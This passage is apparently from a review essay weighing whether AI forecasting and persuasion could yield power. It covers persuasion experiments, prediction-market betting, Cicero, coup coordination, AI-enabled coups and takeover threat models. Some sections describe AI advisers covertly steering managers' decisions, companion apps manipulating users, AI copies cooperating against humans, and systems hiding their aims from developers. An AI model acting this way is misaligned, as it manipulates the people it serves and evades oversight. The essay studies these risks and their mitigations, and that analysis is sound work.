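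The researchers also tested only one strategy, and it was cautious. They told the chatbot not to bring up UBI where it did not fit naturally, and they did not train the model to be more persuasive. A bolder chatbot might be more persuasive if it steered conversations towards its topic or chose slanted sources for its web searches. We don't know whether it could do this for months without driving users away. Participants had also agreed in advance that they might see persuasive material, which may have made them more suspicious than ordinary users.

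Most conversations used DeepSeek V3.2, and only 28 percent of participants ever switched to the more capable Claude Sonnet 5. Neither was among the best models by late 2026, but both were very persuasive when they had someone's full attention. In a separate test, one open conversation about UBI moved opinions by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude. In 60 simulated conversations that offered an opening, DeepSeek argued its assigned side 45 times and Claude 53 times. Better models would probably persuade more when given an opening, but users would not talk about the economy more often.

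Small effects can still decide a close vote. If ten million people vote on a proposal, half of them use the same chatbot, and it shifts support among its users by one percentage point, that moves 50,000 votes. However, the experiment could not rule out that the true effect on this measure was zero.

### Companion chatbots

Four weeks of paid use creates a much weaker bond than some people have with companion chatbots, which companies offer as friends or romantic partners. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) explains that people confide in them because they are always available, cost little or nothing, and don't seem to get annoyed or pass judgement. A companion therefore gets a lot of its user's attention and learns things about the user that a campaign's chatbot would never find out.

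Companies already use manipulation to hold that attention. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of six major companion apps. In five of them, the chatbot responded to users' goodbyes with tactics such as making them feel guilty, hinting that they would miss something, or describing itself as physically holding them back. These tactics significantly increased engagement. But keeping someone talking a little longer is much easier than changing their vote or gaining access to their savings.

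Most people do not seem to become attached to companion chatbots quickly. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people either chatted with the companion Replika or played games for three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports a 21-day trial of this kind with 183 participants. Four weeks after that trial ended, word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. But a trial that assigns people to a chatbot at random includes few of the lonely or troubled users who seek one out, and 183 people are too few to reveal much about rare reactions.

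Studies of people who chose to use an AI companion find stronger attachments. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites research that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who reported less loneliness but also more problematic use. It also cites a study of Replika users who felt intense loss when the company changed the chatbot or ended the relationship. People this attached might do a lot to keep a companion, which would give whoever controls it leverage that a political canvasser never has. These studies cannot show how often attachment leads to serious harm, because they look at people who already had a strong bond. News stories about chatbot relationships that went badly wrong have the same limitation.

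### Fraud

A fraudster can profit even if nearly everyone ignores the message. Suppose an AI system sends a million messages and 1.7 percent of people reply, as in the midterm campaign. If it persuades one in a hundred of those 17,000 people to send $2,000, it makes $340,000 from 170 victims. For a political campaign, 170 votes would not be worth the effort of sending a million messages.

This calculation shows that fraud can be profitable at reply rates that make political persuasion nearly useless. An AI system that aims to get money or passwords from a few people could therefore succeed even if its average effect on the public is small. The calculation does not show how much AI improves a fraudster's chances, which depends on how many people already fall for human fraudsters and how well banks and phone companies block fraud.

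### People who are already listening

An AI system has much less trouble getting people's attention when they come to it for advice. They have already chosen the topic and want an answer, so a biased system can slant its recommendation without first having to raise the subject. The chatbot that sold sponsored books in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues had this advantage. Hardly anyone asks a chatbot how to vote, and Velez and colleagues suspect that people who raise politics are the most engaged and hardest to persuade. An AI system is likely to have more influence over choices people are still undecided about, such as which supplier to use or which job applicant to interview.

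Small groups that work with an AI system every day are also easy to reach. In the UBI experiment, each person who used the persuasive chatbot had about 65 conversations with it in eight weeks, and it raised the topic in only 3.4 percent of them, or about two per person. An assistant that helped an office plan its budget might discuss that budget with the same manager ten times a day, or 400 times in eight working weeks. It could also explain its view at length, because the manager would want to hear it.

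*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* extends this to an AI that can influence a person directly, along with their close allies and nearly all the information they see. The colleagues who would normally correct a false belief might then share it. No experiment has yet tested this argument about future systems. People who consult an adviser daily also have more chances to catch its mistakes, like the quiz takers who stopped trusting Claude's misleading answers within ten questions. A manipulative assistant would probably last longer if it usually gave good advice and misled people only on a few decisions whose results they could not easily check.

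## How could forecasts and influence be turned into power?

An office assistant that sways a manager's budget decisions gains power only because the manager controls money. An AI system with good forecasts could also get money directly by betting on them. A system that can influence people could win over a few in key positions, become an adviser that many depend on, or make better deals than its rivals. Betting is the simplest route because it requires no influence over anyone.

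### Betting on better forecasts

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who learns the results of baseball games over a private wire while others still accept even-money bets on them. If the wire is always right, the gambler should stake everything on every game and will double the money each time. If the wire sometimes errs, staking everything gives the highest average winnings but leads almost certainly to ruin. For example, a gambler who wins 55 percent of even-money bets and always stakes everything will average 6.7 times the starting sum after 20 bets. But that average comes entirely from the 1 in 156,000 chance of winning all 20, because a single loss leaves the gambler with nothing.

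Kelly's solution is to stake a fixed fraction of one's wealth. Suppose a contract on a prediction market costs q dollars and pays $1 if an event happens. If the event's true probability p is higher than q, wealth grows fastest when the trader stakes the fraction (p − q)/(1 − q) of it. The average growth per bet, in the natural logarithm of wealth, is then

g = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

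If the price is 0.50 and the true probability is 0.55, the trader stakes 10 percent of their wealth on each bet. The growth rate g is then about 0.005 per bet, so wealth doubles in ln(2)/g, or about 138 bets. The growth rate rises roughly with the square of the trader's edge, so an edge of 10 points would double wealth in about 34 bets, while an edge of 1 point would take almost 3,500.

A good forecaster may still earn nothing, because g is zero when the price already equals the true probability. A trader who believes the probability is 55 percent when it is really 50 will lose half their wealth in about 138 bets. An AI system makes money only if its forecasts are closer to the truth than the market's, and by enough to cover its costs. In the example, paying one cent more per contract would lengthen the doubling time from 138 bets to 216. Forecasting as well as the superforecasters is therefore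 not enough if prices already reflect what they know.

### Why the growth stops

Scott Alexander reports on Astral Codex Ten that a startup founder's AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. That is almost 16 doublings. With an edge of 5 points, each doubling would take 138 bets, so the whole gain would take about 2,200 bets, or 72 a week. Alexander notes that an AI system can bet on hundreds of markets a week, so that edge would be enough to explain the profit if the bets were independent and fees were negligible. Luck may also have helped, and founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it.

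Alexander asked the founder whether another seven months would multiply the money by 100,000 again, to $200 billion. The founder said no, because the AI had already taken the easy money on Kalshi and others with similar systems were starting to compete for the rest. Kalshi's size makes this answer plausible. Gouker (2026), in *What We Learned About Robinhood And Prediction Markets In Q3 Earnings*, puts total trading on Kalshi in the third quarter of 2026 at about $142 billion, nearly half of it in parlays, which are combined bets that pay only if every part comes true.

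Kelly's exponential growth depends on stakes that rise with wealth. In Kelly's example, a gambler may bet only one dollar a week and can't reinvest the winnings, so they add up instead of multiplying. A shallow market has the same effect on a rich trader. Suppose the trader with a 5-point edge can stake at most $5,000 before the price moves. Once the trader has $50,000, each bet earns $500 on average, however rich the trader becomes. Getting from $50,000 to $1 million would take 1,900 bets, compared with about 600 if stakes could keep growing. Kelly also observed that people who bet against wrong odds push the odds towards the right ones, and thought the same probably happens in the stock market.

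General-purpose models have done much worse than the founder's system. In *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, each traded with $10,000 of real money. They lost between 16 and 31 percent in 57 days on Kalshi, where the researchers chose the markets. They lost only 1.1 percent on average on Polymarket, where they could search for their own opportunities, but they traded there for only the last month. Models that did more research did no better. These models are now old, and they lacked the specialised programs that forecasting startups build around a model, so the losses are weak evidence about the best current systems. But they do show that a well-informed model can still be bad at judging when the market is wrong.

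The markets that can absorb the most money are probably also the hardest to beat. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) tests whether traders could have profited on Kalshi by following election models based on polls. In the presidential contests, following any of these models would have lost money, even before fees. In the much thinner market on control of the House of Representatives, FiveThirtyEight's model scored better than Kalshi (0.233 against 0.264, where lower is better), though a single contract is too little evidence to rule out luck. Traders could still have profited in the presidential market by using Polymarket's prices to bet on Kalshi, which would have earned 73 cents per dollar on the national result, but the same strategy lost money on races for governor.

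The stock market could absorb far larger bets than Kalshi. Another founder told Alexander that an AI system was beating the market by 25 percent, with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the market as a whole rose or fell. Alexander says this could be luck, but thinks AI may be especially good at finance because the problems are well defined and there is plenty of data. But professional trading firms are looking for the same profits, and they can use AI too. Betting could plausibly earn an AI system's owner a few million dollars, enough to pay for computers and staff, but there is no evidence yet that it could make anyone rich enough to dominate an economy.

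### Winning over key people

Average effects on the public can be a poor guide to power, because some people control far more than others. If a merger needs a majority on a board of seven, and each member independently has a 40 percent chance of voting for it, it has a 29 percent chance of approval. Raising every member's chance by one percentage point would increase this to only 31 percent. Securing one member's vote would increase it to 46 percent, and securing two would increase it to 66 percent. In a referendum with ten million voters, raising support from 40 to 41 percent would not change the result.

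Persuading one person completely is harder than influencing many people slightly, but a persuader can spend months on a single board member. *Slightly super persuasion will do* argues that control of OpenAI or of Anthropic's Claude would give vast leverage to anyone who wanted power, so an AI system might need to win over only a few company heads. The post also argues that, for reasons like this, existing political systems would probably be vulnerable to a superintelligence, even one that could not invent a decisive new technology.

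No experiment has tested AI persuasion on ministers, generals or chief executives. They usually know more about the issues they decide than the public does, but the nearest evidence suggests that knowledge offers only modest protection. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among listeners who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. However, those listeners had nothing at stake, whereas a minister may lose office for following bad advice and also hears from officials, lobbyists and colleagues who want the opposite of what the AI recommends.

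A persuader can sometimes change what powerful people do without changing their opinions of anything except one another. Suppose an officer gains 1 unit of benefit from joining a coup that succeeds, loses 4 from joining one that fails, and gets 0 for staying out. If P is the officer's estimate of the chance of success, joining is worthwhile when

P × 1 − (1 − P) × 4 > 0

which means that P must exceed 80 percent. If every officer thinks the chance is 60 percent, nobody joins and the coup fails. If every officer thinks it is 90 percent because the others seem ready, they all join and it succeeds. In both cases the officers' expectations brought about the result, whatever they thought of the government.

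This is powerful but hard to control. Imagine ten officers, of whom one will act alone, another will join once one person has acted, another once two have, and so on. All ten end up joining. Now suppose the officer who was waiting for one person is slightly more cautious and waits for two. Nobody follows the first officer, and the plot collapses. To forecast the outcome, a plotter would have to know almost exactly how many others each officer is privately waiting for, much as Martin and colleagues' simulated forecaster had to know the quality of each post. Opponents can exploit the same fragility, for example when one respected general publicly declares loyalty to the government.

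### Advice worth following

An adviser does not need to win arguments if people already have good reason to follow its advice. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* says that a sales pitch is the wrong picture of AI persuasion. Trusting a very capable AI will usually be in users' interest, but they will find it hard to notice the rare occasion when something is wrong with its advice, and to care enough to investigate.

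A manager who makes 400 decisions a year might get 80 percent of them right alone and 95 percent right with an AI adviser. Following the adviser would prevent 60 mistakes a year, so the manager should usually follow it even when its reasoning is too complicated to check. In, say, 40 of those decisions, two suppliers are equally good for the company. An adviser that slightly prefers one of them can recommend it all 40 times without lying or harming the company. If a thousand managers use the same adviser, that supplier wins 40,000 contracts a year, and the adviser has a lot of influence over the industry without giving any manager grounds for complaint.

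This influence could also grow by itself. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, points out that people would bring more problems to an AI known for solving them. They would then reveal more about what they want, which would help the AI solve further problems. Prediction matters a great deal here because the AI earns trust by correctly predicting what will happen if users follow its advice.

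Alexander expects institutions to start relying on AI forecasts if these become clearly better than human ones. Businesses would ask how much a new product would earn, partly because their investors would ask the same thing, and political consultants would ask how each advertisement would affect a candidate's chances. Alexander also thinks people may accept a precise probability such as 11 percent more readily from a machine than from a human expert, because they already imagine AI thinking that way.

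Trust may not spread so easily. Alexander notes that intelligent people with access to AI still state opinions that they could quickly find to be false by asking it. Alexander also asked two forecasting systems whether the United States and China would sign a treaty to slow down AI, enforced by technical checks on data centres. One gave it a 1 percent chance and the other 2.2 percent. Alexander continued to support the campaign for such a treaty, reasoning that the question was too unusual for the systems to be reliable. That may well have been right. A good record on short questions with clear answers is weak evidence that a system can predict rare decisions, such as whether to go to war, and these decisions matter most for power.

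Rulers have long depended on advisers with interests of their own, and they commonly protect themselves by consulting several who disagree. This works less well if all the advisers run on the same AI model, because they may make the same mistakes. For instance, Anthropic's shopkeeping agent and its AI boss both failed to notice that an onion contract was illegal.

### Deals and alliances

Political power also comes from making agreements that other people want to join. Binder's main example is Lyndon Johnson, who led the Democrats in the US Senate in the 1950s. The position had almost no formal authority, and the two previous leaders had lost re-election. Senators got committee seats largely by seniority and often did not get the ones they wanted. Johnson treated all 203 seats as tradable and persuaded senators to swap. He also found out who needed campaign money, who needed a bill to pass,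 and who only needed voters to see them support it. Many senators disliked and distrusted Johnson, but they came to depend on his deals.

Binder compares this to a financial market maker, who profits by trading with both buyers and sellers. An AI could play the same role with far more people, since it could keep track of what each person wanted and search many more combinations of trades. Binder concludes that a sufficiently intelligent AI could be superhumanly persuasive using only honest methods, because it would have better deals to offer.

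A deal with an AI can benefit the company that makes it, even if many such deals together leave every company worse off. Suppose each of 100 companies can gain $1 million from a deal with the same AI, but each deal makes the AI more powerful and so costs every company $20,000 in lost bargaining power. A company that refuses gives up $1 million and saves only $20,000, so all of them accept. Each then gains $1 million from its own deal and loses $2 million from the 100 deals combined. The companies could avoid this by agreeing on a limit, or by dealing with several competing AIs. Binder thinks competition could keep any one AI's share of the gains small, but also that a slightly better AI might use its early gains to pull further ahead.

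The best-known experiment on AI negotiation used Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players represent European powers before the First World War. Players need allies to get far, so they talk in private and make promises they are free to break, then all reveal their moves at the same time. In 2022, Meta built an AI system called Cicero that inferred other players' beliefs and intentions from their messages, used these to plan its moves, and wrote messages to further its plan. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* reports that across 40 online games, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 percent of people who had played more than once. Meta AI (2022) presented Cicero as a breakthrough towards AI that could negotiate, persuade and work with people.

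Later research found that Cicero owed little of its success to persuasion. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran about two dozen more games with humans and Cicero. They recorded what players intended to do before talking, what they said, and what they then did. They counted it as persuasion when a player changed a planned move to one that another player had suggested. Cicero won nearly every game, including against top players. But it persuaded and deceived people less than the human players did, and the humans could reliably tell that it was an AI.

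Wongkamjan and colleagues also had copies of Cicero play 180 games against one another. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. The best form of communication gained a copy 0.2 more supply centres (the territories that decide the game) than sending random messages, and the true benefit may have been zero. Playing as France instead of Russia gained it 2.8. A strong starting position therefore seems to have helped Cicero much more than communication did, though this test probably understates the value of talking to humans, since copies of the same system may predict one another well without any messages.

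These results weaken the case that Cicero gained power through influence, but they support a more direct link between prediction and power. All seven players move at once, so playing well requires anticipating the other six. Cicero was apparently better than humans at this, or at choosing moves that worked well against whatever the others were likely to do. An army or a company could benefit from the same skill without persuading anyone.

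Human players can also learn from such systems. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports what professional Diplomacy players said about Cicero and Diplodocus, another Meta system, which plays a version of the game without talking. Diplodocus often abandoned areas that humans would consider vital and pushed into places it could defend more easily. One professional, Zijlstra, now plays more like this when under attack, seizing safe areas such as Scandinavia instead of putting home territory first. If opponents can copy a system's strategy by watching its moves, its advantage may not last long.

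Cicero came out about a week before ChatGPT, so its weakness at persuasion is poor evidence about current models, which are more persuasive than expert humans in text conversations. But the people they were trying to persuade in those conversations were not competing with them. A rival negotiator has reasons to distrust what an AI says and can walk away from a bad offer.

### Does a takeover require superhuman persuasion?

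In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch argues that AI is reasonably likely to become far more persuasive than the best human persuaders in the near future, and that this ability is key to many of the earliest and most probable routes to an AI takeover. Superhuman persuasion could also do great harm without a takeover, for example by spreading false beliefs that leave people less able to manage the arrival of superhuman AI.

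The argument is most convincing for an AI system that still needs people to act for it, since better persuasion would get it more help from more important people. One weakness is the assumption that AI could become much more persuasive than the best human persuaders. *Slightly super persuasion will do* expresses increased doubt about this, because people who could persuade others probably had more children throughout history, so evolution may already have made humans very good at it. Linch also acknowledges that industries built on persuasion have adopted language models at about the normal rate for office work. Software engineers have adopted them much faster, as one would expect where AI can already do many tasks at a professional level.

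In December 2026, after most of the article was written, Linch began to doubt whether superhuman persuasion will come before fully automated AI research. This was after a report by the evaluation group METR on how much AI is speeding up AI research, and Linch now also leans towards making a pause in AI development a higher priority. If automated research does come first, an AI might gain other abilities, such as designing weapons, before it has to rely on persuasion, which would then matter less in the earliest routes to takeover. But automated research could also make AI more persuasive, so superhuman persuasion might follow soon after.

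In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes), Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems could defeat humanity without being superhuman at anything. He assumes that a company develops an AI that can do any job a human could do remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes much more computing power than running it. Using a published estimate of the computing power needed for each, Karnofsky calculates that the computers used for training could then run several hundred million copies for a year, equal in number to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and do research that lets each computer run more of them.

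Karnofsky's conclusion depends on the copies cooperating against humans, which the essay assumes to ask what would happen next. If they did, they would not need to be as persuasive as Zhou Enlai. They would still need some human allies to provide property and computers that nobody else could switch off, but they could recruit these allies with money as well as by manipulation or threats. Many companies and governments would have their own AIs, but Karnofsky argues that this would not help if all the AIs were on the same side. The outcome would then depend on the total strength of AIs compared with humans.

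Such a population may achieve less than its size suggests. Several hundred million AI traders would compete for the same few mistakes in market prices, so they could not each earn what one skilled trader earns today. Copies of one model also tend to make the same errors, so consulting a million of them would hardly improve a forecast, although they could still do a million different jobs. The argument is strongest for work such as programming and research, where extra workers add to what the others produce, and weaker for forecasting and trading. The argument also implies that evidence against superhuman persuasion would not be enough to rule out a takeover.

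### Who would gain the power?

AI systems cannot legally own money, so when one makes a good bet, the winnings go to whoever holds the account. But if an AI adviser recommends a supplier to a thousand managers, the power belongs to whoever determines which supplier it prefers. That could be the managers, the company that developed the AI, or the AI itself if it has acquired preferences that nobody chose.

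Users gain most when they have a better system than their rivals. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that political campaigns and lobbying firms with the most capable AI could defeat opponents who have a stronger case or more talented human advocates. A developer can influence all its users at once by changing its model's instructions. Velez and colleagues' hidden instruction was one such change, but it had little effect on opinions about basic income.

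Linch and Karnofsky worry mainly that an AI system could gain power itself, which would require it to pursue its own aims and keep its developer and users from stopping it. Other researchers focus on people who use AI to seize power. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) identify three dangers: AI workers loyal only to an institution's leaders, AI systems with secret loyalties, and a few people having exclusive access to abilities that would help them carry out a coup.

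AI workers loyal to a single leader would make persuasion less important. Even dictators have needed soldiers, police officers and officials to obey them, and those people could refuse. A leader who could replace most of them with AI would need to persuade only the rest. The officers in the earlier example could then no longer stop a coup by staying out of it.

nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, estimates a 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what the people in charge of it intend. Scenarios that include a head of government account for more than half of this probability. In the two likeliest, a dictatorship gets ahead of democratic countries in AI, or a democracy's own leader joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes led by the head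 of an AI company add up to only about 8 percent, mainly because the company's own government could see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

These figures combine personal guesses with a simple model and have wide ranges, so the exact percentages are less informative than the reason for rating governments above companies. A government already has an army, courts and the power to tax, so it needs much less extra influence to take control than a company does. An AI system acting for itself would start with even less than a company. But nonplus assumes that AI does what its controllers intend, which leaves out the possibility that a leader seizes power with the help of AI and then finds that the AI does not obey.

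## When would the gain in power stay modest?

An AI system acting for itself would start with so little power that it would need a large advantage over the people and organisations in its way, and it may never get one. Those people will have AI tools of their own, and its rivals may be equally well equipped. Much power also comes from things other than forecasting and persuasion, and people may learn to resist AI influence.

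### People with AI advisers

Barak and Edelman expect that by the time a very powerful AI exists, people will have many other AI systems to help them. They therefore think the relevant contest is between AI systems that pursue long-term goals and people assisted by AI systems with short-term goals, not between AI and unaided people, as takeover stories usually assume. A goal is short-term if others can judge the result on its own merits, as with a bridge design or a choice of shares for next week. Raising a company's value over ten years and taking over the world are long-term goals.

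Barak and Edelman argue that humans would lose control only if two hypotheses were true. The first is that a powerful AI with long-term goals will exist, which they accept for the sake of argument. The second ("Loss-of-Control Hypothesis 2") is that in several key fields only such systems will be powerful, so that a company or country using only AI with short-term goals would be at a severe disadvantage. If the second hypothesis is false, a hostile AI could be stronger than humanity is today and still lose, because people would by then have powerful short-term AI to help them.

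Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other consists entirely of AI. Both have excellent AI engineers, so the all-AI firm can gain an advantage only through top-level decisions, which take years to play out. Barak and Edelman expect extra intelligence to bring diminishing returns over such long periods, which would keep the advantage small. They also think researchers may be able to extract useful short-term components from a long-term system, so the human-led firm might copy some of the advantage. They mention Stockfish, a chess program that adopted ideas from the self-taught program AlphaZero and now beats programs trained in AlphaZero's way.

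Heninger thinks people with narrow AI tools are unlikely to compete effectively with a superintelligence. As Heninger writes for AI Impacts, the argument suggests the gap in skill is smaller than one might expect but does not show that it is close to zero.

The human chief executive also has to improve on the AI adviser's decisions. Suppose the two disagree about 100 yes-or-no decisions a year, so one of them is right each time. If the executive is right about 60 of them, always overruling the adviser produces 20 more correct decisions than always following it. If the executive is right about only 30, always overruling it produces 40 fewer.

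In chess, people no longer help the strongest computers play better. Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, argued for years afterwards that a human and a computer together could beat the strongest computer. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, estimates that humans stopped contributing around 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the computer's advantage in chess to its speed, but the reply points to fields where speed was not the obstacle. For example, human efforts to predict the shapes of proteins levelled off at about 40 percent accuracy, and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold then reached about 90 percent. This is a problem for the idea that humans are close to the limit in most fields, but less so for Barak and Edelman, who expect AI to excel where people can check the answer.

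Today's agents can work on long tasks. According to *AI 157 Burn the Boats*, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 14.5 hours, as measured by METR in early 2026. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 453*, describes MirrorCode, a test in which agents work on their own to rebuild complex existing programs, some with thousands of lines of code. But a long task like this can still have a short-term goal in Barak and Edelman's sense, because anyone can run the finished program and see whether it works. The shops and the café that Andon Labs handed over to AI are closer to Barak and Edelman's thought experiment. The AI managers did badly enough that a human-led firm would probably beat an AI-led one today.

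However, Andon Labs used an ordinary model to run a café, not one built specially for long-term work. It gave the model a goal, some tools and several months. The same model could have advised a human manager instead, so whether an AI runs a firm or only advises it may depend on how people choose to use it. If handing over control becomes more profitable, competition will push firms to do it.

The human-led firm also needs AI advisers that serve its interests. An adviser that had learned to hide its mistakes, or that favoured the rival, would be worse than no adviser. Barak and Edelman suggest using short-term AI systems to monitor other AI, but those monitors would have to be trustworthy too.

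### Rivals with equally good AI

Suppose two lobbying groups want opposite decisions, and each group's chance of winning equals its share of their combined persuasive force. If a and b are the two groups' force, then

P(A wins) = a / (a + b)

Without AI, each group has a force of 10 and a 50 percent chance of winning. If AI triples the force of both, each group's chance is 30/60, still 50 percent, so both are paying for AI just to keep the same chance. If only group A has AI, its chance rises to 30/40, or 75 percent.

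A shared gain can still harm outsiders. If a third group with a force of 10 has no AI, its chance falls from 10/30, or 33 percent, to 10/70, or 14 percent.

The best reason to expect advantages to cancel out is that success attracts imitators. The founder whose AI made $2 million on Kalshi did not expect to do so again, partly because others with similar systems had started to compete. But persuasion cancels out only if both sides reach the same people. Two campaigns may text the same voters, while a manager who consults one assistant all day may never encounter a rival system.

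A temporary lead can also have lasting effects. Suppose two companies are each worth $100 million and grow by 10 percent a year. One of them gets an AI that raises its growth to 30 percent, and the other gets the same AI two years later. By then they are worth $169 million and $121 million. Both then grow at the same rate, so the first company stays 40 percent larger. If the lead had lasted ten years, the first company would be more than five times as large. In politics or war, even a short lead could be decisive, because the winner may be able to stop the loser from catching up.

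More computing power helps even when everyone uses the same model, though not always in proportion. A campaign with ten times the computing power can pick the best of 100 draft messages instead of the best of 10, which makes the gain from choosing only about 1.6 times as large. But the same increase would also let it hold ten times as many conversations with voters or run ten times as many AI workers.

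Hackenburg and colleagues point out that equal access for users would not limit the companies that supply the AI. Those companies could favor one side in a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. But cheap persuasion could also spread power more widely by helping small charities and local activists compete with better-funded opponents. The number of independent suppliers would partly determine which effect is larger. If every campaign in a country used one company's model, the campaigns' advantages could cancel out while the company gained influence over all of them.

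### Power that comes from elsewhere

People today are biologically similar to their distant ancestors, yet they can change the planet's climate. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that humans are powerful because of their knowledge and technology, and that debates about AI should be about power instead of intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system. An AI cannot remove those limits by improving its own design. For instance, better forecasting does not give it legal permission to construct a building or the authority to sign for a bank account.

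Suppose a company needs one month to choose a factory site, two months to negotiate the purchase, 18 months to get permits and 36 months to build. Even an AI that chose the site and closed the deal instantly would cut the total by at most about 5 percent, from 57 months to 54, because the permits and construction would still take just as long.

Organisations also have good reasons to be slow to act on predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the health-software company Epic that was supposed to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so part of its success came from flagging cases that doctors had already noticed. Narayanan and Kapoor also reviewed about 50 uses of software to make decisions about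 individuals, such as predicting crime or child abuse, and found that most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods.

Laws can also remove an advantage. Automated trading probably contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices. New rules followed, including circuit breakers that halt trading for everyone when prices move too sharply, even for traders with faster or cleverer programs. The self-driving car company Cruise lost its licence after taking more risks than its competitor Waymo, and Narayanan and Kapoor think this was a large part of why it fell behind.

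*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that intelligence has always gone together with power, and that people needed intelligence to develop technology. It accepts that the most powerful people are not the most intelligent, but points out that they hire people who are. AI systems could likewise hire people and other AI systems. This is a good answer to the claim that intelligence hardly matters. But hiring takes money, so the argument better explains how AI could give more power to people who are already rich than how an AI could gain power starting with nothing.

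The reply also disputes that organisations will adopt AI as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours. The reply objects that such surveys leave out much business use, and says that programmers at some companies now write very little code by hand. In any case, figures from 2024 are a poor guide to late 2026.

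A more serious weakness is that an AI might persuade the people who run institutions. In the factory example, an AI that talked officials into granting the permits in six months instead of 18 would save 12 months, four times as much as it saved by choosing the site and closing the deal. Laws and property rights therefore limit an AI's power only if the people who enforce them are hard to influence or have to answer to others. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, although armies can override the law and seize property.

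### Warnings, labels and limits

People may become harder to persuade once they know what AI can do, but telling them that a message comes from an AI does not seem to be enough. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message in favour of a policy, written by GPT-4o. They told some people that an AI had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. The messages raised support by 9.74 percentage points on average, with no significant difference between the groups, even though almost 95 percent of those who saw the AI label believed it.

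Labels do no better in conversation. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested such a label on 1,500 British adults, who each discussed a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. The chatbot shifted opinions by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with one. People learned very little from the label, since at least 98 percent of those who did not see it also realised they were talking to an AI. But when the researchers also revealed the chatbot's aim and quoted its instructions, including one to hide that aim, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

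A much vaguer warning may work about as well. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told people that someone can instruct an AI to persuade or manipulate, and that it may present only one side of an issue. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, such warnings reduced persuasion by 48 percent. Also telling people which side the AI would argue made no detectable difference. People apparently became warier of these political conversations, but their trust in AI in general did not fall significantly.

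Warnings did much less in the experiment where a chatbot sold sponsored e-books. Salvi and colleagues warned some customers and labelled the promoted books, but this did not significantly reduce the share who chose one. Perhaps people resist less when they have no opinion to defend. If so, warnings would also do little to protect the many routine decisions that officials and managers don't feel strongly about.

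Distrust can make AI less persuasive, even when the AI is right. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had ChatGPT argue with 2,144 Americans about economic beliefs that most economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. When people read beforehand that ChatGPT was biased against their party, its persuasive effect fell by 28 percent and they argued back more. As politicians increasingly accuse AI models of bias, the models' influence may shrink without any new law, though people would then also reject good advice.

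A persuader could try to avoid these reactions by hiding its aims. Velez and colleagues found that hidden persuasion had little effect in everyday use and concluded that a company wanting a large effect would have to persuade openly. Open persuasion is easier to regulate and more likely to drive customers away.

None of these experiments shows how long a warning keeps working. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that people may get used to warnings. They add that a company could lie about its chatbot's purpose, so they want such disclosures to be legally binding and open to audit. An AI system acting against its developer's wishes would have no reason to disclose its aims. A general warning like Orchinik and Rand's would still apply to it, but someone who relied on the system every day might soon forget the warning.

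Checking what an AI says is harder than distrusting it. Hackenburg and colleagues found that false claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and that listeners felt they had learned just as much from them. If each claim took two minutes to check, the 37 claims in an average AI conversation would take 74 minutes, about five times as long as the conversation. Another AI could check them much faster, but people would need to be able to trust it.

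Limits on what an AI system may do can work even when it is persuasive. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer audits, constant monitoring, reversible actions, and access limited to what each system's task requires. They do not think a human should approve every decision, because the human would either approve without real scrutiny or lose out to competitors who skip the approval. For example, a company might let its AI assistant make small payments freely but require two people to approve large ones. If the assistant had a 10 percent chance of persuading each person to approve a bad payment, and they decided independently, it would persuade both only 1 percent of the time. If both consulted the same assistant and trusted its answer, the second approval would add little protection.

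Such limits cost money and slow work down, so organisations may relax them when competitors do or when nothing has gone wrong for a while. They also take time to put in place. Barak (2026) wrote early that year in *State of AI safety* that AI's abilities were still growing exponentially and that society was not ready for it.

### When small advantages add up

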